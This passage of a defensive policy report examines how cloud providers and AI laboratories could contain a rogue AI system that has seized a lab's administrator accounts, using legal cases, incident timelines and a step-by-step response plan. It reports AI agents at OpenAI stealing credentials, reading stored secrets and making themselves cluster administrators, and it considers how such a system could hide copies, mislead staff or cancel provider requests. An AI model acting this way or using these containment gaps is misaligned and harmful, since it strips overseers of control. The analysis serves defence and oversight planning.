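| Evidence | Microsoft's own business records | A published legal measure naming the company | None, because the deletion was automatic |
| Time from trigger to action | 50 days | About four days | About a year, with nobody aware of it |
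| Scope | Certain storage and AI services | Staff email and other Microsoft services | A private cloud running much of the business |

The Guardian reported on 6 August 2025 that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, gathered through mass surveillance. Microsoft opened a formal review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it (Microsoft, 2025). On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some of the unit's services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

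Smith wrote that Microsoft had not looked at the customer's content. The reviewers used financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found evidence about the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments. The case is good evidence that a provider will act against a powerful customer without a court order and without reading the customer's files, if an outsider supplies the missing facts.

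But it took seven weeks, and the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the country within days of the first article, according to the Guardian's report, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. An AI system that learned of a review could presumably do the same with a copy of a model.

Microsoft also knew whom it was dealing with. The unit was using the service as its commanders intended, and Microsoft could discuss its decision with the Israeli defence ministry. The managers of a compromised laboratory, by contrast, would not have chosen what was happening on its machines. They would probably welcome a suspension, but the provider might be unable to tell which messages really came from them.

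Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025, and about four days later its staff lost access to their Microsoft email and Teams accounts. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of European law and that neither Indian nor US law required it to suspend the services. Microsoft had restored them by 30 July, before the court ruled on those arguments.

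Microsoft moved much faster here than in the Israeli case. The sanctions named Nayara, so Microsoft had nothing to investigate, and a provider that ignores sanctions risks penalties. It reversed its decision about as quickly once Nayara had gone to court. The quick reversal was reasonable because nobody doubted that Nayara's managers spoke for the company, but it would be dangerous if a hostile administrator at a laboratory could get a suspension lifted by sending a convincing threat to sue.

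Providers have also read a government measure narrowly. In March 2026, the US defence department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and some investors feared that the company could lose all its business with military suppliers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on anything unrelated to defence, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* reports that Google and Amazon also kept offering Claude outside defence projects.

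This dispute was mainly about selling Claude, not about running Anthropic's machines, and nobody claimed that Anthropic had been compromised. Still, all three companies had a large commercial interest in Anthropic and kept working with it as far as they thought the rule allowed. They probably wouldn't cut off a laboratory because of a vague official warning. An order that named the account and the required action would be much harder to interpret narrowly.

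### What a mistake can cost

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, lost its private cloud in early May 2024. Google Cloud later explained that its staff had left one setting blank when they created the environment, so the system gave the environment a fixed term and deleted it when the term ended. UniSuper got no warning, because the system sent notices only when a customer had asked for a deletion. Members could not use their online accounts for about a week, and the fund rebuilt its systems from backups that the deletion had not affected.

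The accident is evidence of how much worse a deletion is than a pause. If Google had stopped the machines and kept the disks, it could probably have restored the service much sooner. A provider that suspends a laboratory should therefore make sure that no automatic clean-up starts while the account is closed. The accident is not evidence of how well providers judge whether a tenant is compromised, since nobody at Google had decided to remove UniSuper.

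Even a pause can be expensive. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $180 million a day. If everything stopped, it would lose $20 million of sales in less than three hours. A mistaken shutdown would cost less, because Anthropic spreads its work over several providers and some customers would return later.

### When a suspension is worth the risk

A provider deciding whether to suspend a laboratory can compare the expected harm of each choice. Let *p* be the chance that the laboratory is compromised, C the harm from suspending it if it is not compromised, and H the harm from leaving it running if it is. Suspending has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × C, and doing nothing has an expected harm of *p* × H. The two are equal when *p* is C/(C + H), so the provider should suspend the laboratory when *p* is higher than that.

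Suppose C is $20 million and H is $2 billion, counting everyone's losses. The threshold is then 20/2,020, or about 1 percent. But the provider's contract might leave it with only $50 million of the harm, while the laboratory and outsiders bear the rest. If the provider considers only its own losses and would bear the full $20 million cost of a mistake, its threshold is 20/70, or about 29 percent.

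The single alarm in the earlier example meant a 9 percent chance of compromise, which falls between the two. If every tenant in that example were a laboratory like this one, suspending after each of the 1,095 alarms would cause about 1,000 wrongful suspensions, costing $20 billion, and prevent 95 disasters, saving $190 billion. That is clearly worthwhile for everyone together, but not for the provider alone, which would pay $20 billion to avoid $4.75 billion of its own losses.

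The provider would do better to wait for the second check. It would then suspend about 40 sound laboratories at a cost of $800 million and save itself $3.8 billion. But the check would also clear 19 compromised laboratories, which would cause $38 billion in harm, and the provider would bear less than $1 billion of that.

The threshold changes a great deal with what the provider counts. All of these figures are illustrative.

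| What the provider counts | C | H | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's losses | $20 million | $2 billion | 1% |
| Only its own losses | $20 million | $50 million | 29% |
| Its own losses, with liability limits that leave it $2 million of the cost of a mistake | $2 million | $50 million | 4% |
| Its own losses, plus a 1% chance of losing a contract worth $10 billion in profit | $120 million | $50 million | 71% |
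| Its own losses, when the intruder could also reach other tenants | $20 million | $500 million | 4% |
| Everyone's losses, when suspension would prevent only a tenth of the harm | $20 million | $200 million | 9% |

Liability limits can therefore make a provider quicker to act, because they also protect it when it suspends the wrong customer. Fear of losing a very large contract can make it slower, and can easily outweigh the effect of the limits. The last row applies to a laboratory that uses several providers. If one provider shut out an AI system, the system might carry on using another's machines, so each provider might wait for the others to act first.

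The rule omits the work that the laboratory loses even when a suspension is justified. It also covers only an immediate choice between a full suspension and doing nothing, although a short isolation would have a smaller C and so a lower threshold.

At 3 a.m. on a Sunday, the decision may fall to one engineer rather than to the company as a whole. She could lose her job for shutting down the provider's biggest customer by mistake, but hardly anyone will blame her if she calls her manager and waits. Her threshold for acting may therefore be well above the provider's, unless the provider has told her in advance which steps she may take alone.

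### Would it act or wait?

There is most reason to expect a provider to act quickly when it can see the danger for itself. Google and AWS already act on exposed keys automatically, presumably because an occasional mistake does little harm. AWS also suspended Parler with a day's notice. An AI system that attacked the provider's control plane or another tenant would threaten the provider's business far more than Parler did.

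A provider should also be more willing to act when the laboratory wants it to. In both of Microsoft's cases the provider acted against its customer, but a compromised laboratory would often be asking for help. If its managers could prove who they were and put the request in writing, the provider would have little reason to fear losing the contract, and might lose it by refusing.

The argument for expecting delay is based on cases where that request doesn't come. A laboratory could tell its provider in good faith that nothing was wrong, as OpenAI might have done on 27 June. Its managers may also have reasons to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, and any company in that position would be reluctant to have its machines suspended the week it listed. A provider that owned part of the company would be reluctant too.

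Without the customer's consent, the provider would have to rely on its own evidence, which may be limited if the laboratory uses confidential computing. It would also risk a lawsuit, and a court might not accept its reasons. Waiting for a government order would protect it from much of the blame. But an order could take days, and officials would probably have to ask the provider what was happening before writing one.

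A provider would probably isolate a laboratory's machines within hours if they were attacking other tenants, and might do so within minutes if they were attacking the provider itself. It would probably respond more slowly to an attack on an outside company, because the victim isn't its customer, though publicity could speed up the response. It would be least likely to act promptly if an AI system kept a copy of itself running on machines the laboratory had already paid for. The copy would harm no other tenant and wouldn't affect the provider's revenue, and the laboratory's managers might not know there was anything to report.

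## How would the provider and the laboratory's security team respond together?

A willing provider can block an intruder, but it can't clean up a laboratory's account alone because it doesn't know which identities belong to real employees or which saved copies of a model are sound. The laboratory's security team knows these things but may no longer be able to act on them. There is no public example of a provider and a laboratory responding together to such a case, so the closest guides are official advice, the contacts between OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026, and an older case in which a company had to close after trying to regain control of its cloud account.

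### What NIST recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on responding to security incidents, which is voluntary for private companies. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), known as SP 800-61 Revision 3, is the current version. It replaced a version from 2012, when responders usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new version no longer explains how to carry out each task, because those details change too often and vary too much between organisations.

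Nelson and colleagues recommend that a customer's contract define what the provider may do on the customer's behalf. The contract should specify, for example, whether the provider may immediately turn off a service to contain an incident, and whether it may share sanitised details with other customers. They also suggest that customers consider authorising cloud providers in advance to contain certain incidents automatically, such as a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a service. Blocking a flood is a much easier decision than blocking a suspected administrator, because the provider can see the flood for itself.

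A company's policy should name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment. The company also needs a way for outsiders to report incidents, including attacks they believe are coming from its machines. This advice is sensible for a laboratory too, but it mostly assumes that the organisation's responders still control its systems and can tell the provider what they want.

### Who can open a case

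AWS has a team of security engineers, available at all hours, for incidents on the customer's side of the shared-responsibility model. They examine AWS's service logs, help find the cause and recommend how to recover. Any customer can reach them by opening a support case. Customers without a paid support plan can mark the case only as a general question, while those on the Enterprise plan can mark it as a critical business risk. In 2022, AWS wrote that customers with an account team could contact that team first, but that AWS would "always require" a support case as well.

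Customers can also subscribe to AWS Security Incident Response. AWS aims to give a first reply to each case within 15 minutes, but makes no such commitment for later replies. The customer opens a case through the web console, a programming interface or the command line, all of which normally need working credentials.

AWS's support pages also require a sign-in, and the tenant's permissions determine who may use them. An AI system with administrator rights could therefore presumably reply to a support case, remove the security team's access to it, or read it, including any recovery plan the laboratory had described there.

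*AWS Help*, a copy of an AWS playbook on an unofficial website, tells customers to open the case from the first affected account, which helps AWS confirm that they own it. It also mentions a form for customers who can't get into their account. If those instructions are current, a laboratory that has lost control of all its administrator accounts can still ask for help, but it would have to prove its identity another way.

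According to AWS, its engineers can also contain an intrusion on the customer's behalf if the customer has first granted the necessary permissions and stated its preferences. By default, the engineers need approval in each case before containing anything proactively, but the customer can authorise them in advance to contain any resource they have confirmed as compromised. This authorisation would save time if a single key were stolen. However, the engineers work through roles in the customer's account, which a hostile administrator could probably delete. AWS would then have to rely on its power to suspend the account.

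Microsoft has an incident-response team and Google has Mandiant, and customers can put either on retainer to avoid negotiating a contract during an attack. But a consultant who investigates for the laboratory can't necessarily order the provider's engineers to block an account. A laboratory should ask each of its providers for a telephone number that reaches someone with that authority, and ask whether that person will open a case for a caller who can't sign in.

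### How OpenAI and Hugging Face found the connection

OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact about the July intrusion three days before either knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents whose underlying model was unknown. Hugging Face had already closed the flaws the agents used, rebuilt the affected machines and told the police. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

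OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face again the next day. The two companies then found the matches described earlier: two stolen credentials, the address of OpenAI's Artifactory store and an outside account that the agents had used.

According to OpenAI, the matching credentials meant the two companies might be investigating the same incident, and the other details strengthened the connection. This caution was reasonable, because two thieves can find the same leaked credential. The address of OpenAI's internal software store would be much harder to explain in an unrelated break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and announced the connection publicly on 21 July.

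The theft from Hugging Face had ended by 13 July, so the delay did not worsen it, but OpenAI kept running the tests until 19 July. If the companies had compared technical details on 17 July, OpenAI might have stopped the tests two days before agents read OpenAI's stored secrets and became administrators of its cluster. OpenAI does not say whether Hugging Face had found the Artifactory address by then, so this may not have been possible. Hugging Face also had to defend itself during the delay without knowing who had attacked it or whether they would return.

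A cloud provider could easily miss the same opportunity. When a customer calls to ask whether somebody else's incident has affected it, the provider's staff will naturally treat the customer as a possible victim. They should also ask whether any of the intruder's addresses or accounts belong to that customer. In July, a few such details were enough to connect the investigations without either company handing over its customers' files.

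### Hugging Face's choice of an open-weight model

Hugging Face used AI agents to put more than 17,000 recorded events in order, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It estimated that this took hours instead of the days it would usually have taken.

The safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's first requests because the requests contained real attack commands and harmful code, and the safeguards could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The company instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attack records, and the credentials in them, in-house. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, but it does not argue against safeguards on commercial models.

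This advice applies even to a laboratory that has its own models and can switch off their safeguards. If one of those models is the suspect, the laboratory shouldn't rely on it to interpret the logs. An unrelated open-weight model would be better, running on a few servers that the suspect administrators can't reach and the provider's containment won't disconnect. Someone should still check the original records before acting on an important conclusion, such as a finding that no other account is affected.

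### OpenAI's plan for the next incident

In its August 2026 plan, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. Under the 30-minute rule described earlier, responders to the most severe alerts then have 30 minutes to rule out a real problem before they are expected to pause the activity, though they may end the experiment sooner. OpenAI is also working on stopping evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

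Together, the two limits allow about an hour. On 19 July, an hour after the first alert was 13:03, 100 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets. However, that alert came from an ordinary security tool, and OpenAI states the 30-minute rule only for the monitors that read models' reasoning. OpenAI is developing a wider set of triggers that will include security signals, but the plan sets no deadline for responding to those.

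OpenAI is also building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by type of work, type of agent or task. This should help responders avoid stopping one run while another continues elsewhere.

In the plan, OpenAI promises to clarify decision rights, meaning who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, order containment, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve restoration. OpenAI does not publicly say who will hold each right. It may have good reasons to keep the names private, but its cloud provider would need them to know whose request to follow.

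OpenAI gives cloud providers no role in the plan. The measures are rules and tools for OpenAI's own staff, who would use them through systems that the company controls. These would have been enough on 19 July, when the staff could still log in and stop the tests. If an AI system had locked them out, they might have had the right to order a pause but no way to carry it out. OpenAI may have private arrangements with its providers for that situation.

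### How Code Spaces lost its data

Code Spaces, a company that stored software developers' code on AWS, lost most of its data in 2014 while trying to remove an intruder. According to the company's closing notice, reproduced in *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014), the intruder flooded its servers with traffic on 17 June and left messages in its AWS control panel. When the company replied, the intruder demanded a large payment.

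Code Spaces concluded that the intruder could use the control panel but had not entered its machines, which required private keys. It then changed the panel's passwords. The intruder had already created several backup logins and began deleting things after noticing the attempt to regain control. By the time the company regained control, it had lost all its disk snapshots, storage buckets and machine images, as well as some disks and servers. The episode lasted 12 hours. Some customers could still export their code, but Code Spaces decided it could not survive the refunds and the damage to its credibility.

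The company seems to have been right that nobody had entered its machines, but that didn't save the data, because an administrator can delete a server without logging in to it. The intruder also destroyed some or all of what the company called its offsite backups, which offer little protection if the same login can delete them.

Code Spaces wrote the notice itself within about a day and did not say how the intruder got in or whether anyone called AWS. Infosecurity Magazine's *Code Spaces Demise Exposes Cloud Security Failings* describes the same events by quoting the notice, so it does not independently confirm them. The account is still believable because Code Spaces had no obvious reason to invent a story in which its own password change set off the deletions.

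Defenders should therefore remove all of an intruder's access at the same time, which is difficult if they have to find every identity first. In the AWS intrusion of November 2025, the attacker spread across 19 identities. If responders had an independent 95 percent chance of finding each one, they would have only about a 38 percent chance of finding them all (0.95^19). Even with a 99 percent chance for each, they would miss at least one about 17 percent of the time.

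A provider can make the search less urgent by first refusing deletions and permission changes from everyone in the account. An intruder who notices the response then can't destroy the backups or create more logins, so the defenders can take a few hours to prepare. Code Spaces changed its passwords first, and nothing prevented the intruder from using the other logins.

### A hypothetical response, step by step

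Suppose that at 5 a.m. on a Sunday, a laboratory's duty responder discovers that an AI system is using two administrators' credentials and has created new identities. The laboratory rents all its computing capacity from one provider, which has agreed to apply temporary restrictions at the request of any one of the laboratory's five registered contacts, including the head of security. All timings are illustrative.

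| Step | Time after discovery | Who decides | Who acts | What could stall it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First call | 0 to 10 minutes | The duty responder | She calls the provider's emergency number from a telephone outside the laboratory's systems | She waits for a manager's permission, or the provider insists on a signed-in request |
| Verification | 10 to 25 minutes | The provider's duty manager | An engineer calls the head of security on her registered number | The number is out of date, or she is asleep |
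| Reversible containment | 25 to 45 minutes | The head of security requests it and the duty manager approves | The provider's engineers | Nobody on duty has the authority, or an essential public service would lose its connection |
| Preservation of evidence | 45 minutes to 8 hours | The laboratory's incident lead, with a lawyer | The provider copies disks and control-plane logs; the laboratory copies memory | There is too much data, or the provider is unsure what it may copy |
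| Simultaneous revocation | Hour 8 | The incident lead and one executive | The provider cancels all credentials; the laboratory issues new ones | Executives fear an outage, or responders keep looking for one more hidden identity |
| Rebuilding from trusted copies | Days 1 to 10 | The incident lead and the head of infrastructure | The laboratory's engineers, on clean machines from the provider | Nobody knows when the intrusion began |
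| Restoration | Days 3 to 14 | Three of the five registered contacts | The provider lifts its restrictions in stages | Approvers disagree, or customers press for an early return |

The duty responder needs permission in advance to make the first call, because waking an executive to ask could take longer than the call itself. She should have the basic facts on paper. AWS's case form is a reasonable model, and covers what happened, who discovered it, when the first sign appeared, how urgent the matter is and which accounts it affects. The provider should then open the case itself, somewhere the laboratory's administrators can't see it.

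During verification, one of the suspect administrators may write to say that the call was a hoax. The provider should continue its call to the head of security and also call more of the registered contacts. If none of the five contacts answers, the provider would have to decide using only its own evidence, and would probably do less.

The provider starts containment by blocking deletions, new identities and permission changes, and then isolates the network. It leaves one connection open for the laboratory's responders, who use laptops that have never been part of the affected systems. AWS has an automated procedure that restricts a single user or role and can later restore its access. That would be suitable for one known stolen identity, but in this case there may be other stolen identities that nobody has found.

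The laboratory might prefer to watch the AI system for a while to learn its goal. Nelson and colleagues warn that delaying containment to watch an intruder can be dangerous, because the intruder may gain more access, and they advise responders to consult the legal department before doing so. The danger seems greater with AI agents, which can take many steps during such a discussion. The memory of the isolated machines is a better source of information.

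A large laboratory can't save all of that memory. Copying 2 terabytes from each of 1,200 servers would produce 2.4 petabytes and take almost three days at 10 gigabytes a second. The incident lead might copy memory from only the 40 servers that the suspect identities used most, which would take a little over two hours, and accept that some evidence on the other servers will disappear. NIST also recommends recording each action and protecting the record. The laboratory could use a paper logbook, which would be slower but couldn't be altered by an AI system that controlled the ticketing software.

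The laboratory can list the identities it needs for recovery rather than try to find every compromised one. Suppose the account has 4,000 identities and recovery needs only 60. The provider cancels all 4,000 at once, including those that show no sign of compromise, and ends their open sessions. The laboratory then creates 60 new identities and gives the new keys to staff in person. It must also replace any key that can sign new credentials, because agents at OpenAI used a leftover signing key to make themselves administrators again.

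Revoking credentials in bulk stops every program that relies on them, so an executive should share the decision. Revocation wouldn't help with a deceived administrator, who might keep doing the same things with her new key. Someone she trusts should show her what happened before she gets her access back.

Waiting until hour 8 is safe only if the provider's restrictions are working. If the AI system is still making changes, the provider should cancel the credentials immediately and accept the loss of evidence.

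The laboratory should rebuild from copies made before the first sign of the intrusion. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking such copies for damage and traces of the intruder before using them, and say that a very sophisticated intrusion may also require replacing the hardware. The engineers should also look for other weaknesses, because rebuilding Artifactory did not keep OpenAI's agents off the internet for long.

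A saved AI model is harder to trust than an ordinary file. A laboratory can confirm that nobody has altered a checkpoint since January, but the model might already have had the same problem then. Restarting training from that checkpoint could bring the problem back. The incident lead might therefore keep the whole model family switched off while the laboratory restores its other services, as OpenAI did in July.

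Restoration should begin with the services outsiders depend on most, provided those services don't need the suspect model. OpenAI decides separately for each workload whether to switch a model back on, and sets conditions on the model's network access and monitoring. A provider could lift its restrictions in the same way, watching each workload closely for a day or two before moving to the next. The laboratory and the provider should agree beforehand on the conditions for declaring the incident over, because by the second week both will be losing money and want to finish.

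### If the laboratory uses three providers

Suppose the laboratory keeps its data with one provider, trains models on a neocloud's machines, and runs its public product on a third company's cloud. Its administrators reach all three through one login service, so the AI system can too.

The laboratory's incident lead should coordinate the response, because only the laboratory has a contract with all three companies. AWS offers to help customers coordinate a response across several providers, which could help a short-staffed team, but its engineers couldn't give orders to a competitor. Nelson and colleagues observe that partner organisations in a response are usually peers without authority over one another. The laboratory should also name a substitute in case the incident lead is under suspicion, perhaps an outside response firm that holds none of the laboratory's credentials.

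The providers will not all be ready at the same time. Suppose the data provider can contain the intrusion after 20 minutes, the neocloud after 45 minutes and the product provider after three hours. If each acts as soon as it is ready, the AI system learns of the response after 20 minutes. It then has another 25 minutes on the neocloud and 160 on the product provider's machines, a combined 185 minutes, to do as much damage as it can. If all three wait and act together, the AI system has three hours at each, a combined 540 minutes, but it doesn't know that anyone is looking for it.

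Under the staggered plan, the AI system also has 20 unsuspecting minutes at each provider, or 60 in total. Waiting therefore adds 480 unsuspecting minutes and avoids 185 alerted ones. Waiting causes less harm if an alerted intruder does more than about 2.6 times as much damage per minute as an unsuspecting one (480 divided by 185). The Code Spaces intruder would easily have exceeded that ratio. But if the AI system were already attacking a hospital or copying out model weights, it would be doing serious damage unalerted, and each provider should act as soon as it could. It would be better still to shorten the slowest provider's three-hour response, which causes most of the difficulty.

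To recognise the same intruder, the providers need to exchange account names, network addresses, times and the fingerprints of suspicious files (short codes that identify a file without revealing its contents). They can also compare fingerprints of stolen keys instead of sending one another the keys. They shouldn't need model weights, customers' data or the text of anyone's messages, which a US provider generally can't disclose to another company without the laboratory's consent. The laboratory should consent in writing beforehand to the sharing of a short list of technical details.

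The providers may also be competitors. A list of addresses could reveal roughly how many machines the laboratory rents elsewhere, so the incident lead might collect the details and pass on only what each company needs. This protects the laboratory's business but makes her a bottleneck, and an AI system that deceived her could mislead all three companies. For urgent warnings, the providers' security teams should be able to call one another directly.

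One provider may refuse to take part. The product provider, for instance, might doubt the evidence, fear a lawsuit or want a government order first. The incident lead should ask for the provider's reasons before assuming obstruction, because the provider may have learned something the others missed. For example, a registered contact may have answered its call and denied the whole story.

If the product provider still refuses, the laboratory can act without its help. It can disable the shared login service, which stops new sign-ins through that route, and withdraw any encryption keys it holds itself. The data provider and the neocloud can block all traffic from the product provider's machines. The laboratory can also replace every password and key it ever stored on those machines and keep the new ones off them.

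These measures would protect the other two providers fairly well, but an AI system already running on the third company's machines would keep running. Even if that company supplied only a quarter of the laboratory's capacity, more than a quarter of the risk could remain, because a copy of the model might need only a handful of servers. The other two providers should keep their restrictions on whatever the third company's machines could reach, even if their own parts of the account are clean. The laboratory's recovery could then take as long as persuading the third company to reverse its refusal.

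## Which laws and contract terms could settle the provider's role in advance?

In an emergency, a laboratory could lose hours persuading its cloud provider that the provider is allowed to act and won't face consequences for it. They could settle most of this in their contract beforehand, and a legislature could settle some of it for all providers. So far, lawmakers have focused on the companies that develop AI models, and none of the main AI laws clearly requires a cloud provider to help a customer that has lost control of its administrator accounts.

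### Four roles for providers

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should use cloud companies as intermediaries in regulating AI, much as they use airlines to check passengers' identities and refuse boarding. They propose that providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. Among customers, the scheme would cover only those that use enough computing to build or run the most advanced models. It would also cover companies that supply their own computing, so that a developer couldn't avoid it by calling its use internal.

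When the customer is a victim, the provider's most suitable role is securing, because it means protecting the customer's models and data from theft and attack. Heim and colleagues add that a provider's protections could be ineffective if the AI company neglects its own. A compromised administrator account creates this problem, because the provider's defences admit anyone with a valid credential.

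Record keeping also suits cases where the customer is the victim. Providers already keep usage data for billing, which can help investigators work out afterwards who did what. A provider can collect this data without suspecting the customer of anything, and a hostile administrator can't edit the provider's copy.

As a verifier, the provider would confirm the customer's identity and estimate how much computing the customer used and whether it was training a model or running one. Heim and colleagues think providers could do this without reading the customer's code or data. The estimates would be a useful check on what a laboratory reports about its own work. Confirming the laboratory's identity would help less, because the provider of a compromised laboratory already knows its customer and needs to find out who is controlling the customer's accounts.

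Enforcement means restricting computing for customers that break the rules. Heim and colleagues' examples include disabling an "uncontrollable" AI system, such as one that spreads like a computer worm, which is close to a rogue internal deployment. But their enforcement sequence starts when the provider identifies a violation, and it may end with a report to the regulator. A laboratory that expected its call for help to start that sequence might put off calling. It would be better to let a victim request the same restrictions by a separate route, and to let incident laws govern reports to the authorities.

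*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), an earlier comment to the US Commerce Department, explained why regulators might prefer cloud controls to controls on chips. A government has little say over a chip once a company has exported it, but a provider can restrict rented computing "at any stage". This power makes containment possible, but customers also fear it. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the risk of government overreach and present their scheme as a starting point for debate.

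### California's vetoed shutdown rule

California nearly required providers to be able to stop a customer's machines. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, mainly regulated developers, but one section covered anyone operating a large computing cluster. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, operators would have had to check who their customers were and be able to turn off the machines a customer was using to train an advanced model. They would also have needed written policies for customers renting enough computing to train such a model, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill.

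Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out large and expensive models without considering how risky their uses were. The veto was therefore not a judgement on the shutdown requirement.

The bill would have required operators to be able to shut down a customer's resources, but it did not specify when they should do so or whose request they should follow. A compromised laboratory would therefore have had to convince the provider to act. The requirement would still have been useful, because a provider that rents out bare-metal servers or whole buildings may have no quick way to shut them down unless it is required to prepare one.

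The section also applied only to very large clusters. According to a California Senate analysis of an earlier version, the minimum capacity was 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 50,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. That threshold could be reasonable for a rule about training runs, but a copy of a finished model may need only a few servers, which a laboratory might rent from a much smaller company.

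### The federal customer-identification rule

The US government has tried since 2021 to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) traces the idea to a January 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity, which an October 2023 order on AI extended. The Commerce Department proposed a rule on 29 January 2024.

According to the National Law Review, the rule aimed to make US providers and their foreign resellers identify foreign customers. It would also let Commerce prohibit or restrict access by certain foreign persons or by people in certain places, and require providers to report foreign persons who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

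The rule appears to have stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, removing the main basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order does not depend on the 2023 order, so Commerce could presumably still finish the part on identification.

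Even a finished rule would do little for a compromised laboratory, because the leading US laboratories are not foreign customers and the rule concerns who holds an account, not who is using it. It is most relevant to an AI system that used stolen money or a false company to rent machines elsewhere, because the new provider would have to ask who the customer was.

### Current duties on developers and providers

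The rules now in force or about to take effect put most of their duties on developers. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" for the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. In this report, including the table, "provider" means the cloud company.

| Rule | Status | Closest duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developers of frontier models |
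| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Large developers |
| EU AI Act | Duties for the most capable models apply since August 2025 | Report serious incidents; protect the model and its physical infrastructure | Developers |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days | Developers that sign |
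| EU NIS2 Directive | In force through national laws | Warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident | Cloud and data-centre companies, among others |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary and legally unenforceable | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Six technology companies |

A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 describes duties on developers and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The cluster would make the state a supplier of computing but wouldn't regulate private suppliers. SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A provider could file such a report but doesn't have to, and its contract and the Stored Communications Act might limit what it could include.

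The AI Act may affect cloud providers indirectly. A developer that must protect its model's physical infrastructure but rents the machines can only do so through its contract with the provider. European regulators could therefore ask the developer what it has agreed with the provider about emergencies, although the Act does not prescribe the terms.

The NIS2 Directive, Europe's general cybersecurity law, is the only rule in the table that puts incident duties on cloud companies as such. Those duties mainly cover incidents that affect the company's own services. If an intruder uses a customer's valid key while the cloud is working normally, the provider could argue that its service has suffered no incident. Even if the directive applied, it would require the provider to report the incident, but not to isolate a network at the laboratory's request.

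Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop models, and Google signed the White House accord. They may therefore have duties as developers of their own models, but those duties don't extend to every laboratory that rents their machines.

### How the Fable 5 order reached AWS

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and AWS had removed them from its own service by the end of the day. Fable 5 was a version of the more restricted Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to stop the public from using the model's ability to find weaknesses in software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a letter received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

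Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not separate its users by nationality at short notice. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

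AWS, which sells Anthropic's models through its Bedrock service, told customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces the notice with a time of 1:26 a.m. on 13 June, about four hours after the letter if the time is in UTC. Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* carried the same announcement on 12 June.

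The government gave its order to the developer, and AWS acted on the developer's request. This is good evidence that a provider can withdraw a model worldwide within hours when its customer asks and the law requires it. But we can learn little from it about how an order would reach the provider of a compromised laboratory, because Anthropic's managers were in full control of the company and could make the request themselves. If an AI system had controlled the accounts and email Anthropic used to deal with AWS, the request might never have arrived, or AWS might have received a second message cancelling the request.

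AWS also stopped offering a product, which is a much smaller step than stopping a laboratory's machines. Public accounts of the order don't mention the capacity Anthropic rented for its own work. A copy of Mythos 5 operating without permission on those machines would have kept running.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports and takes effect at once. Next time, it could send one directly to a provider. Just Security says Commerce has often sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warns that any company selling AI-driven cloud products could face the same treatment if Commerce extends its reasoning.

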